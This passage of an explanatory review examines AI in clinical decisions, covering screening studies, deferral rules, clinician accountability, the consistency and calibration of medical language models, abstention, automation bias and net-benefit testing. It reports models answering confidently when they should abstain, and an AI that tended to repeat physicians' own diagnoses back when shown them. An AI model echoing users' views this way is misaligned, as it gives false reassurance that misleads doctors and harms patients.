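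Senior review can also discard correct warnings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of the two original readers with Google's program for 45,602 women. Pairs of readers then settled the disagreements, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed cases that both the reader and the program would have recalled. The pairs raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but also dismissed 93 cancers that the program had flagged. In 80 of those women, the cancer was found only after the original screening.

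Some dismissals were understandable, because the program had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women, out of 93, whose tumour position experts had recorded. Extra information did not always help. Earlier mammograms were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of all the reviewed cases. The readers said these images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them. The images may also have helped them dismiss false alarms.

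Some patients need to be examined sooner more than they need a more accurate opinion. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital for disadvantaged patients that used predicted risks to speed up the evaluation of women most likely to have cancer. Such escalation can help even if the specialist is no more accurate than the usual doctor, because it reduces the harm from delay.

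Clinicians can't review every case that might benefit. Warren and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that the shortfall could reach 40% by 2028. In a shortage, reviewing one patient's case takes time away from another's, so the penalty for deferring rises. If this penalty and the clinician's expected loss add up to 0.8 instead of 0.5, the deferral band in Maria's example shrinks from 2.6–50% to 4.2–20%. If they add up to more than 0.95, deferral isn't worthwhile for any patient.

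If every review takes equally long, clinicians should first see the patients with the largest gain from deferral. With a combined loss and cost of 0.5, that gain is 0.45 for a patient with a 5% risk and 0.10 for one with a 40% risk. Ranking patients by entropy would put the second patient first, because 40% is closer to 50%. If reviews differ in length, the hospital should rank patients by gain per minute of review.

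Reducing the number of cases clinicians read doesn't reduce their work by the same proportion. In the German study, the program tagged 59% of the examinations in its group as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. Removing the tagged examinations would have saved about 46% of their reading time.

Disagreements also create new work. In Warren and colleagues' study, the program halved the number of initial human readings, but the number of cases needing review by a pair of readers rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, assuming that a review takes five times as long as a single reading. That reduction may not help a centre that is short of the senior staff who do the reviews.

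A badly chosen cut-off can quickly overwhelm those staff. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program alongside normal screening without letting it affect care. With a cut-off set using older data, the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. They adjusted the cut-off after about two weeks.

### Who is responsible for the decision?

Some physicians think treatment decisions should stay with clinicians even if a program is more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. They argue that choosing a treatment is different because it has no single correct answer. The choice depends on which risks the patient should accept,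 and many patients differ from those in trials. Doctors often have good reason to depart from the textbook answer, and someone has to take responsibility when they do. Parsons and Rodman see "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" as the clinician's lasting role.

The deferral rule already accounts for much of this argument. A patient's goals and circumstances affect H and B, so a clinician who knows them may choose better than a program that doesn't. A program could take some of them into account if the patient described them. The argument's more distinctive claim is that a clinician should be accountable even when the program would make better decisions. If clinicians' decisions are worse on average, leaving decisions to them for the sake of accountability harms patients' health.

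Parsons and Rodman believe that clinicians who must answer for the result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". Being accountable doesn't always improve the decision. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Agreeing with the tool could lead to needless and harmful care. To override it, the specialist must document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and take the blame if the tool was right. Fear of that blame could push the specialist towards a biopsy that the patient doesn't need. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and isn't a failsafe that patients can rely on.

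Parsons and Rodman add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. Clinicians who approve a program's recommendations without time to consider them would not meet this condition. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, and it is debatable whether this is enough.

A screening service could instead make a named clinician responsible for the routing rule, including its cut-offs and the cancers it misses. Patients may not accept this. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review every woman the program would recall. There is a stronger case for a clinician to discuss the choice and take responsibility for the advice when the decision depends on how a woman weighs one cancer against another, such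 as whether to take tamoxifen.

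## Do medical language models know when not to decide?

The rules for overriding, testing and deferring start from a predicted risk, which a doctor can compare with a treatment threshold. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often doesn't give one. When asked whether a patient needs a transfusion, it may reply "I might hold off" and list some reasons. The doctor can't tell from this reply what risk it is based on or how it balances needless treatment against missed treatment.

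The advice can also change when nothing about the patient has changed. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* explains that language models generate text by drawing each next word from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. By contrast, a fitted logistic regression always returns the same risk for the same measurements.

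### How often the advice changes

In spring 2025, Landon, Savage and colleagues asked six models to make each of four hospital decisions five times (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, 2025). One patient had heart failure and a haemoglobin of 6.9, just below the usual transfusion cut-off of 7. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and decision, the recommendation changed at least once. Of the 120 answers, 18 differed from that model's majority answer for the same decision. The models disagreed with each other about every patient, and split three to three on whether to restart an anticoagulant after a bleeding ulcer.

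The researchers chose these decisions because doctors disagree about them too. A changed recommendation does little harm when the choice is close. But a doctor who asks once sees only one answer, and none of the models' answers included an explicit mention of how uncertain these decisions were.

Consistency varies widely between studies. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, ChatGPT gave the same advice in all three runs for 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were. Those two studies covered different cancers, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models.

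Detailed instructions can make answers more consistent. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a model with web search changed its judgement of urgency in 13 of 50 scenarios over ten runs. A system that carried out a written triage guideline was right in all ten runs for 47 scenarios. When the model only read the guideline, its answers were almost as consistent, but it was right every time in only 43 scenarios and wrong every time in one.

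The wording of a patient's description can also change a model's advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions to change the patient's gender or make the tone more emotional or hesitant. Five models and a group of physicians then judged whether each patient needed a visit, needed a test or referral, or could manage at home. Among cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These figures understate how often the advice changed, because some wrong answers became right. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but that was likely given that the cases were chosen for their stable majority advice. All five models are much older than the best current ones.

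Companies update chatbots without asking the doctors who use them. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbot answers from April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answers changed in 7 of 12 scenarios, Copilot's in 5 and ChatGPT's in 4, with some moving closer to the guidelines and others further away. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these changes.

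Differences between models seem largest where medical opinion is divided. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) describes an Israeli study in which six models correctly advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases. For small thyroid nodules found by chance, however, 42.8% of responses recommended an unnecessary ultrasound. Given identical cases, some chatbots made unnecessary recommendations less than 10% of the time, while others did so 80% of the time.

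### Stated confidence

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, summarise earlier studies as showing that a medical model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. This applies both to confidence the model states in words, such as when a doctor asks how sure it is, and to confidence that researchers calculate from the probabilities of the words in its answer. Those probabilities depend on the wording, so the model gives "pneumonia" and "a chest infection" separate probabilities even though both might lead to the same treatment.

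Tang and Chen instead gave a model a list of possible decisions and trained it to divide 100% among them. On medical images, this reduced one measure of miscalibration by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four types of task, with similar accuracy. The new version also learned from more detailed labels, so the list of decisions may not explain all of the improvement.

The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence scores to patients unlike those in their training data as to textbook cases. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the medical specialty and the type of question, so a good result in cardiology may not carry over to dermatology.

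Even perfectly calibrated confidence has to be compared with the treatment threshold. If a model is 90% confident that an ovarian tumour is benign, the remaining 10% risk of cancer is high enough to justify surgery.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. All eight first answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Repeating a question can't reveal an error that all the answers share, and refitting a risk model has the same limit.

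Wang and colleagues added two checks for cases where all eight of the model's answers agree. One compares the reasons behind the answers, and the other shows the model evidence against its answer. Between 14% and 27% of wrong answers changed in response to this evidence, compared with 3% to 6% of right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change.

They then built a rule, using both checks, to keep the error rate below 15%. It answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong. Yet answering every unanimous MedQA question would have met the 15% limit. The rule leaves so many questions unanswered because they had only a limited number of calibration questions to show that the limit holds. With more calibration questions of the right kind, it could answer about 90%.

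### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction can turn a language model's output into a set of plausible answers if the possible answers are known in advance. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice medical questions, aiming for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. Accuracy was generally lower when the sets were larger, although GPT-4.1 was sometimes an exception.

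Much of that relationship follows from the method, because a less accurate model has to include more options to reach 90%. The relationship doesn't show that large sets identify the particular questions a model gets wrong. Removing an important fact from each question enlarged the sets much less than adding an "abstain" option did. A doctor who relied on set size could therefore easily overlook that a crucial fact was missing.

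### Declining to answer

Machcha and colleagues also checked whether models abstained when they should. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important fact from each question, then asked human annotators whether an expert would decline to answer the altered version. The annotators said yes for 38 of 49 questions (78%). A model from the Qwen family abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%).

It also abstained on 2 of the other 11 questions (18%), so this small sample doesn't show that it abstained more often when it should have. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstained unnecessarily, because 5 of its 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate. But abstaining on randomly chosen questions would have been appropriate 78% of the time. The instructions may have contributed to the low abstention rate, since they stated that one option was correct and asked for the model's "best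 effort".

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", presented as a safety-critical choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. A model that picks a diagnosis without seeing the question is probably treating the task as an exam, where guessing usually isn't penalized.

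Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, found the same tendency in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When they removed the correct option, five models still chose an answer for 53% to 82% of questions. Telling the models to abstain when uncertain lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. With this instruction, four of the models lost almost no accuracy on ordinary questions, but Grok 3 lost more.

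Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the problem. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) includes cases in which a model chose the wrong letter but gave acceptable advice in its own words. Handler and colleagues therefore also used open-ended health questions. The five models answered inappropriately in 21% to 45% of cases, as graded by other language models. The rate was highest when a question lacked context but contained no sign of danger (73% to 96%), and much lower when it suggested an emergency (5% to 36%).

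That pattern is less alarming than the averages suggest, because a hasty answer usually does more harm in an emergency. But the pattern is still a problem for patients whose serious illness starts with vague symptoms.

Scoring can reward caution. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which a confident correct answer gains as many points as a confident error loses, and "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 did best on safe answers, while Gemini 3 Pro was right most often. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold doesn't suit decisions in which one kind of error is far worse than another.

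The most encouraging results come from Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), which tested 20 models on 900 synthetic patients. Each model read a summary of the patient's symptoms and history and could flag a dangerous condition for urgent attention. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra missed about 2% of serious cases and flagged 27% to 28% of benign ones. The scoring counted a miss as seven times as bad as a needless flag, so some excess caution was reasonable.

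However, the test left out patients whose summaries didn't contain enough information to settle the right answer. Those are the patients for whom a model most needs to recognise that it can't decide. In an earlier audit, reviewers judged 27% of models' answers about such patients unsafe, compared with 15% for the patients the test kept. AI systems, including some of the ranked models, wrote the audit's reference answers. Cortico Health Technologies sells clinical software.

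### Decide, ask or defer

When a model declines to answer, the case may need another fact or a doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) treated these as separate choices. The study revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the recorded evidence for each of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 evidence states. In each state, a model could give a diagnosis, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. The model had no information about how much evidence remained.

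The models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. At least two chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states, including 37 of the 50 where they had all the evidence. In those 50 states, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more evidence 50% of the time.

These differences don't show which model was right, because Yang and Wu had no reference for the best action. They also ran GPT with its reasoning switched off but did not fix a setting for the other models. Their instructions didn't specify how bad a wrong diagnosis, a delay or a referral would be. Whether the evidence is "sufficient" depends on this, so each model in effect applied its own threshold, much as doctors do.

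Yang and Wu then examined whether Qwen asked useful questions. In the 105 states where it asked and a fact was available, they compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random. After seeing its chosen fact, Qwen gave 71 diagnoses, of which 46 were right. After a random fact, it gave 60, of which 40 were right. The chosen facts led to 11 more diagnoses, 6 more right and 5 more wrong. Chance could explain the increase in correct diagnoses, and the evidence that the chosen facts made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis is borderline.

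The extra options did not clearly make Qwen safer. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask for more information, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong. That is two fewer wrong diagnoses but 27 fewer correct ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong diagnosis is more than 13 times as bad as failing to diagnose a case the model would have got right. Part of the loss comes from the study's design, because 25 of Qwen's requests came when the record contained no further information. In a real clinic, a doctor could have examined the patient or ordered a test.

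The patients were also simpler than real ones. Each had one of 49 conditions on a list that the model could see, and the model could ask only one question, from a fixed set. A hospital could repeat the experiment with its own patients' records and state in the instructions how harmful each error would be. It could then vary the stated harms and check whether the models' choices changed.

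## How do clinicians and patients respond to uncertainty signals?

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that diagnostic software "will never say that it doesn't know". A program that leaves uncertain cases to clinicians would address this complaint, but it only helps if they then decide those cases at least as well as they would have without the program.

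### How clinicians decide after a deferral

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read about nine real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which is sudden, severe difficulty breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have several of these or none, so clinicians decided separately whether to give each of the three treatments.

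The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a program scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. These 134 first had to confirm they understood that a deferral didn't mean the program had ruled the condition out.

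The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which of the program's 135 predictions to withhold. The 28 they chose were only about 10% accurate. No real uncertainty signal finds errors this reliably, so the experiment shows how people react to a deferral, not whether a program can defer on the right cases. The table covers treatment decisions for the conditions in those 28 predictions.

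| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment of patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment of patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

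The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The size of that fall is also doubtful, because the figures come from separate statistical models, and error rates of 41% and 42% would normally mean an accuracy of about 58%, not 55%.

Tiredness or haste could have contributed to the missed treatments along with deferral, because every clinician saw the cases without AI first and no group continued without it. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, which fits this explanation, although the clinicians who saw wrong predictions had another reason to miss them.

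Jabbour and colleagues propose two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the program had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the cause without one, which psychologists call availability bias. If either explanation is right, clinicians should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments for the withheld condition than they did without AI. The rate was 41%, compared with 40% without AI, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a decrease.

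The effect seemed to depend on whether clinicians had used AI before. Among those who said they had not used it in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% under deferral. Among those who said they had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its original 61%. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and only 37 of the clinicians who saw deferrals reported having used AI. Clinicians who reported using AI were also more likely to be older, male and physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). The survey question asked whether clinicians had used a "clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI.

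### Following wrong advice

The case for withholding predictions rests on evidence that clinicians follow wrong ones. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed similar patients. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. If those effects held elsewhere, clinicians would diagnose more accurately without the model once more than about 28% of its predictions were biased.

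University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy even when the predictions were explained. Some explanations gave clinicians evidence that the prediction was unsound, because they showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Training may not prevent this either. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent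 machines*, describes one of these cases, a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The altered advice suggested ALS instead and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

Physicians with accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the misleading cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none or how much the training helped.

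In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug, and told physicians that an AI had classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. In fact, all the patients responded alike. Each physician decided whether to treat 60 patients, one at a time, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, which gave them evidence that could have exposed the AI's error.

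In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of those with the unfavourable label. About 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label therefore went untreated, which meant 6 or 7 fewer recoveries. The label also led physicians to overrate the drug for "highly sensitive" patients. On a scale of effectiveness where the right answer was 50, they rated it at 70 for those patients and 51 for the rest.

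The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. This error can't be attributed entirely to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels. The difference between the two ratings is a better measure of the AI's influence than either rating alone.

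Following the label also made it harder to discover that the label was wrong. A physician who treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients saw what happened without the drug in only three of them. In practice, doctors would know more about the disease and the patient, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may be sensible for someone with no other information. The researchers recruited the physicians online and relied on their word that they were doctors.

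So far, there is only weak evidence for the precaution of having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, 48 physicians assessed heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

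Doctors who judge a case before consulting the AI can also be falsely reassured if they then show it their diagnoses, because they may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial of 70 physicians, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them, and in 3% when it had not.

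Wrong advice matters less if it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a program's help. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), while in 477 readings (9.1%) the pathologist diagnosed the sample correctly with help but incorrectly without it. Pathologists' accuracy rose with help at every level of the program's confidence, so withholding its least confident predictions could have made the diagnoses worse.

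### Which signals change decisions?

Few researchers have tested uncertainty signals on clinicians. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and only two had tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, showing certainty improved diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

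*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which may be one of those two studies, tested confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis with an AI that was about 80% accurate. When the score was low, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain or loss. When the score was high, accuracy fell slightly. The paper suggests that participants relied on the AI too much, but this explanation is uncertain because they did not agree with the AI significantly more often.

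Other signals have changed trust, but no one has shown that they improve decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a program's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. Adding information about uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if physicians still catch the bad outlines, and neither trust scores nor review times can show whether they do.

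The most detailed comparison of signals tested 272 American adults from an online panel rather than clinicians. The participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, and *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the basis for advice to physicians.

Each participant made 40 guesses, with help from an AI that was right 32 times. The researchers chose its eight errors so that half came with high confidence and half with low. One group saw only the predictions. Three other groups each also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a group was more likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions than the group that saw only the predictions.

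| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Odds ratio for following confident errors | Odds ratio for following unconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 (not significant) | 1.38 (not significant) |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

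Seeing either a confidence score or the model's accuracy for similar people helped participants reject errors that came with a warning, but made them more likely to accept errors that came without one. The benefit therefore depends on what share of errors come without a warning, which the researchers had fixed at half. If a medical program makes most of its errors with high confidence, showing its confidence score could do more harm than leaving it out.

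*Beyond Confidence Scores* makes a stronger recommendation than these results support. It recommends showing doctors how the AI performed on similar past cases, and describes this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In those cases, participants who saw this information were more likely to follow the AI's error than those who saw only the prediction. They were less likely to follow it than participants who saw confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance, and confidence scores led to slightly more correct guesses overall.

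The gains are also less certain than they look, because the researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Showing accuracy for similar people added 2.5 percentage points compared with the randomised group that saw only predictions. With about 55 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance.

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a non-medical study, found that participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence across 120 decisions, however accurate the participants were. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced this effect, but doctors seldom get such feedback because outcomes may take months to appear. If a hospital lets doctors override a model whenever they feel sure, the model may have influenced how sure they feel.

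None of these experiments tested an uncertainty interval around a patient's risk or a set of possible diagnoses. A doctor can compare an interval with the treatment threshold, whereas a figure like "82% accurate for similar patients" counts needless and missed treatments as equally bad. But a doctor might take an interval that includes the threshold as a reason to reverse the recommendation, which is usually a mistake. A set that contains both "disease" and "no disease" gives the doctor about as much information as a deferral, so it could have the same effect on missed treatments.

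### Are overrides right more often when the model is uncertain?

Doctors who use uncertainty well should override a model mostly when it is wrong. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) appears to have measured how overrides vary with a model's confidence. It analysed a language model's diagnoses for 6,689 hospital cases of heart disease and reported an override rate of 99.3% when the model's stated confidence was between 70% and 79%, and 1.7% when it was 90% or more.

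No clinician made any of these overrides. A formula did, by calculating a score for each diagnosis and counting a low score as an override. For most of the less confident diagnoses, the score was

score = 0.6 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × length

and an override was any score below 0.65. Similarity measured how closely the model's diagnosis matched the one in the hospital's records, which a doctor deciding whether to accept the advice would not yet have. Confidence had the largest weight, so low confidence was bound to produce more overrides. Yu and colleagues also report that their method cut overrides from 88% to 33%, but they achieved this by adjusting the formula, and it is no evidence that doctors would accept more of the advice.

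There is much less evidence from real care. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, so the program made no difference to patients' outcomes. In the German breast screening study, only about 1% of the women radiologists recalled despite a "normal" tag had cancer, so radiologists were rarely right to override a confident prediction. The study has no matching figure for uncertain cases because the program gave no recommendation to override in those cases.

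Doctors' overrides could be right much more often in uncertain cases than in confident ones even if their judgement added nothing. When the only choice is whether to treat, an override is right whenever the model is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong in 40% of uncertain cases and 5% of confident ones. A doctor who tossed a coin to decide when to override it would, on average, be right in 40% of the uncertain overrides and 5% of the confident ones. If treating wrongly and withholding treatment wrongly were equally harmful, these overrides would make decisions worse on average, because the model is right more often than not in both groups.

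### Telling patients about uncertainty

Riley and colleagues spoke to several groups of patients who advise researchers. Members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were so that they could weigh their options. A group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, thought doctors should include uncertainty intervals when they explain a choice of treatment.

One member of that group remembered a consultant giving a patient a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable the figure had been. This person thought an interval might have led to different treatment and would have helped the family weigh the benefits of treatment against its side effects. They also called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of a model's uncertainty.

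An interval would have shown the family how uncertain the 70% estimate was, but it would not have settled the question about side effects. The answer depends on how much each treatment improves the chance of survival, and two treatments could differ greatly in this even if the 70% estimate were very precise. A family facing such a choice needs an estimate of survival with each treatment, and the uncertainty in the difference between them.

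People who join advisory groups may also want more information than most patients do. They told Riley and colleagues what they would like to know, but that is not evidence that intervals help patients make better choices.

Some researchers worry that discussing uncertainty could make patients anxious and reduce their trust in health professionals. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which advises on materials that help patients choose between treatments, urges caution because uncertainty may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand". A review that Riley and colleagues cite found that reactions may depend on the patient and on how the doctor explains the uncertainty. Discussing uncertainty might also reassure some patients, for example if the doctor can say the estimate is precise for people like them.

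A risk interval is likely to confuse people because it adds uncertainty about the risk to uncertainty about the outcome. Patients may easily read an interval from 20% to 40% as their own best and worst cases, although both ends describe groups of people.

Even careful wording can confuse uncertainty about a patient's risk with chance variation in outcomes. Riley and colleagues suggest telling a patient with an 80% predicted risk of recurrence that "between about 78 and 100" of 100 people with the same estimate will have a recurrence. But even if the risk were exactly 80%, the number would vary by chance between about 72 and 88 in groups of 100. It would be more accurate to say that the best estimate is 80 in 100 and that the long-run average could plausibly be from 78 to 100.

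Riley and colleagues want models to calculate uncertainty for every patient, but they don't recommend that doctors always show it. The interval is least useful when it can't affect the choice, as with the 85-year-old man who would decline a biopsy anyway. The Ewing sarcoma group member similarly asked whether the precision of a prognosis matters if only one treatment is available, and accepted that some patients and parents would rather not know.

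The interval is more useful to someone whose own threshold falls inside it, especially if a further test could help. A doctor could begin with the best estimate, ask whether the patient wants to know how certain it is, and explain what would change if the risk were higher or lower. Patients may ask how sure the doctor is without being offered the interval, so the doctor should have it ready.

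## How can an override rule be tested?

An override rule sets out when a clinician should decide instead of the model. A hospital should adopt one only if patients do better with it than without it. Researchers usually test this by measuring net benefit, which uses the treatment threshold to weigh missed disease against needless treatment. Counting correct decisions isn't enough, because it gives both errors the same weight.

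### Net benefit and decision curves

Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. Each true positive (TP), a treated patient with the disease, gains B. Each false positive (FP), a treated patient without it, loses H. Dividing the total by the number of patients, n, and then by B gives

TP/n − (FP/n) × H/B

The threshold determines H/B. Since t = H/(H + B), 1 − t is B/(H + B), and dividing the first by the second gives H/B = t/(1 − t). So

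net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one needed treatment. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that an increase of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 patients with no extra false positives.

A decision curve plots the model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefits of treating everyone and treating nobody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) recommends such a plot when the best threshold is unknown or varies between patients. A reader should compare policies at one threshold at a time. Millard and colleagues warn against averaging along the curve without further assumptions, because the weight on false positives changes with the threshold.

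*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to read these comparisons. A model beats treating nobody if the disease is more common than t among the patients it selects for treatment, and it beats treating everyone if the disease is less common than t among the rest.

### Scoring only the patients the model keeps

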